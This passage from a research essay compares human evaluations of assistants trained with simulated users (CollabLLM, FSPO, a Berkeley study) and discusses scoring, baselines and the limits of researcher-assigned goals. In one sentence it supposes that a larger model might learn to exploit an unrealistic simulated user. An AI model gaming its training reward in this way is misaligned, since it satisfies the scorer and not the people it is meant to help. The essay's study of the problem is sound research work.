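The first two studies may have measured the same small benefit, and chance alone could explain why only one detected it. CollabLLM's average rating for document quality was only 0.12 points out of ten higher than the better baseline's. If individual ratings varied by about one point, that lead would correspond to winning about 53 percent of comparisons, which is inside the 46.5 to 54.9 percent interval that Suh and colleagues found for basic role-play. CollabLLM had a larger advantage over the untrained model in the share of documents rated very good. That advantage would correspond to winning about 62 percent of comparisons,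 but its margin of error extends to almost no difference.

If the difference is real, the type of task can't explain it, because both studies asked people to write the same three kinds of document. It could help explain, though, why the photograph study succeeded with a prompted simulator. A photograph has details that the assistant either recovers or doesn't, and Suh and colleagues found that the choice of simulator mattered least for tasks that tend to have a correct answer.

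The scoring is a better explanation. In the photograph task, the assistant gets almost no reward unless it learns something the request left out. Wu and colleagues compared drafts with a complete article and also rewarded engagement, which asking questions helps to raise. In the Berkeley experiment by Suh and colleagues, the judge had only a short summary, for example that the user wants to turn a website into a PDF, so an assistant could score well with a complete, tidy answer without finding out anything more. People said the role-play assistant did roughly this.

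But the assistant that practiced with the trained simulator learned from the same judges and the same short summaries, and people preferred it, so an assistant can improve even when the scoring standard is vague. A vague standard may make the simulator's behavior more important, because the assistant then has to learn what users want from how they react. If a role-played user politely accepts a stiff draft, for example, the assistant has no reason to write a better one.

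The useful behavior in the photograph study was also unusually easy to transfer to real people. A question about the background helps with almost any photograph, and nearly anyone who can see the picture can answer. Making writing seem personal depends much more on how people respond, so an unrealistic simulator can do more damage there. This explanation fits the results, but Suh and colleagues don't report how often their assistants asked questions, which would help test it.

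Some of what people liked about CollabLLM may also have come from GPT-4o, a stronger model, rather than from the simulated user. GPT-4o wrote the assistant's side of the first training conversations, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama learned from the better responses. The Berkeley assistants, by contrast, learned only from rewards on responses they had written themselves.

The Berkeley study's side-by-side comparisons may have hidden some of the benefit. After each choice, both assistants continued from the chosen response. If one assistant asked a good question and the participant answered it, the other could use the answer in its next draft. A participant who wanted to see a draft might also pass over the question. Wu and colleagues had each person stay with one assistant, so a good question could improve that assistant's later responses. But the side-by-side design affected both of the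 Berkeley study's trained assistants, so it can't by itself explain why only one of them improved.

The sizes of the gains are hard to compare because the baselines differ. FSPO's baseline had no information about the participant, while the untrained assistant in the photograph study had to ask questions and was bad at it. The second Berkeley comparison, between two trained assistants, is a stricter test because both received the same amount of training.

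Small assistants can improve, since both FSPO and the better Berkeley assistant have 3 billion parameters. Suh and colleagues also repeated the training with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the simulators ranked in the same order on WildBench. But none of the assistants in these human studies has more than 8 billion parameters. A much larger model may gain less because it already asks sensible questions, or it may be better at exploiting an unrealistic simulated user.

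An experiment with four assistants could settle much of this. Developers could train two with a role-played user and two with a trained simulator. All four should start from the same model and the same real opening messages. Within each pair, one assistant would be scored against a detailed goal and the other against a short summary. If the detailed goal removed the difference between simulators, the scoring would be the likely cause of that difference.

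### Assigned goals

In all of these studies, the researchers largely decided what people would ask for. The photograph task gave participants a goal outright. The writing studies let them choose, but only from a list. FSPO's participants judged answers by their own taste, but they had not asked the questions. WildBench comes closest to a real need, since real people typed its requests, but those people never saw the new answers:

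| Test | Source of the request | Who or what judged the result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing studies | A topic chosen from a list | The participant |
| Photograph study | An assigned photograph | Similarity to the photograph and its description |
| FSPO's study | A question from the researchers | The participant |
| WildBench | A real user's conversation | AI judges with a checklist |

A brief search found no trial in which people brought their own needs to an assistant trained with simulated users who had hidden goals, and judged the results themselves.

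Studies that use people to check simulated customers also assign those people goals. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) tells participants to respond as the user in a written task, complete every request, and add no information beyond the instructions, but otherwise to behave naturally. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) gives people somewhat more freedom. It takes its tasks from τ²-Bench, whose scripts sometimes tell the simulated customer to act like a mysterious person who reveals little. It removes such instructions about manner and keeps the objectives and constraints. Participants could therefore hesitate, react and phrase things in their own way, but they were still pursuing somebody else's request.

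Researchers have good reasons for assigning goals. A known photograph gives every participant the same standard and makes the result measurable. Suh and colleagues chose the writing topics partly to protect privacy, since people who bring their own tasks may paste in personal emails. They tried to make the topics feel real by letting people choose something familiar and think about the audience first.

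These precautions also exclude many of the requests for which hidden goals matter most. Participants in the Berkeley study were told not to enter sensitive personal information, including health and financial details. But a tenant who wants help with an email to a landlord may need to mention a late payment, an earlier argument and the fear of losing the flat. Someone writing about learning a language has fewer reasons to hold something back, and loses little if the assistant misunderstands.

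An assigned goal also stays the same throughout the conversation. Participants in the photograph study could look at the target whenever the assistant asked about it, so they rarely had to decide what they wanted. A person planning a retirement speech has nothing comparable to look at. In the writing studies, by contrast, people could change their minds after reading a draft, but the researchers did not measure whether the assistants helped them do so.

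None of the studies tests whether the pipeline's goals occur in realistic proportions. Suppose researchers recruited 100 people to ask about the indemnity clause and told 40 of them to act as lawyers. Because the researchers chose the mix of goals, an assistant trained on the same mix would do well even if lawyers rarely send that request.

A service with existing users could avoid this by randomly assigning each new conversation to one of two assistants. Researchers wouldn't need to know anyone's goal, because chance would distribute the goals about evenly between the two. The next day, they could ask people whether they had used the answer and what they had to change. Many users would ignore the question, and those who replied might be unusually pleased or annoyed. The researchers would therefore also need to compare how often people rephrased a request or gave up with each assistant.

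Some users could also agree to write a private note before the conversation, saying what they want and why. Comparing these notes with the goals that a pipeline generates for the same opening messages would show which needs the pipeline invents too often and which it misses. Writing the note might make people clearer about their needs, so the trial should also include users who don't write one.
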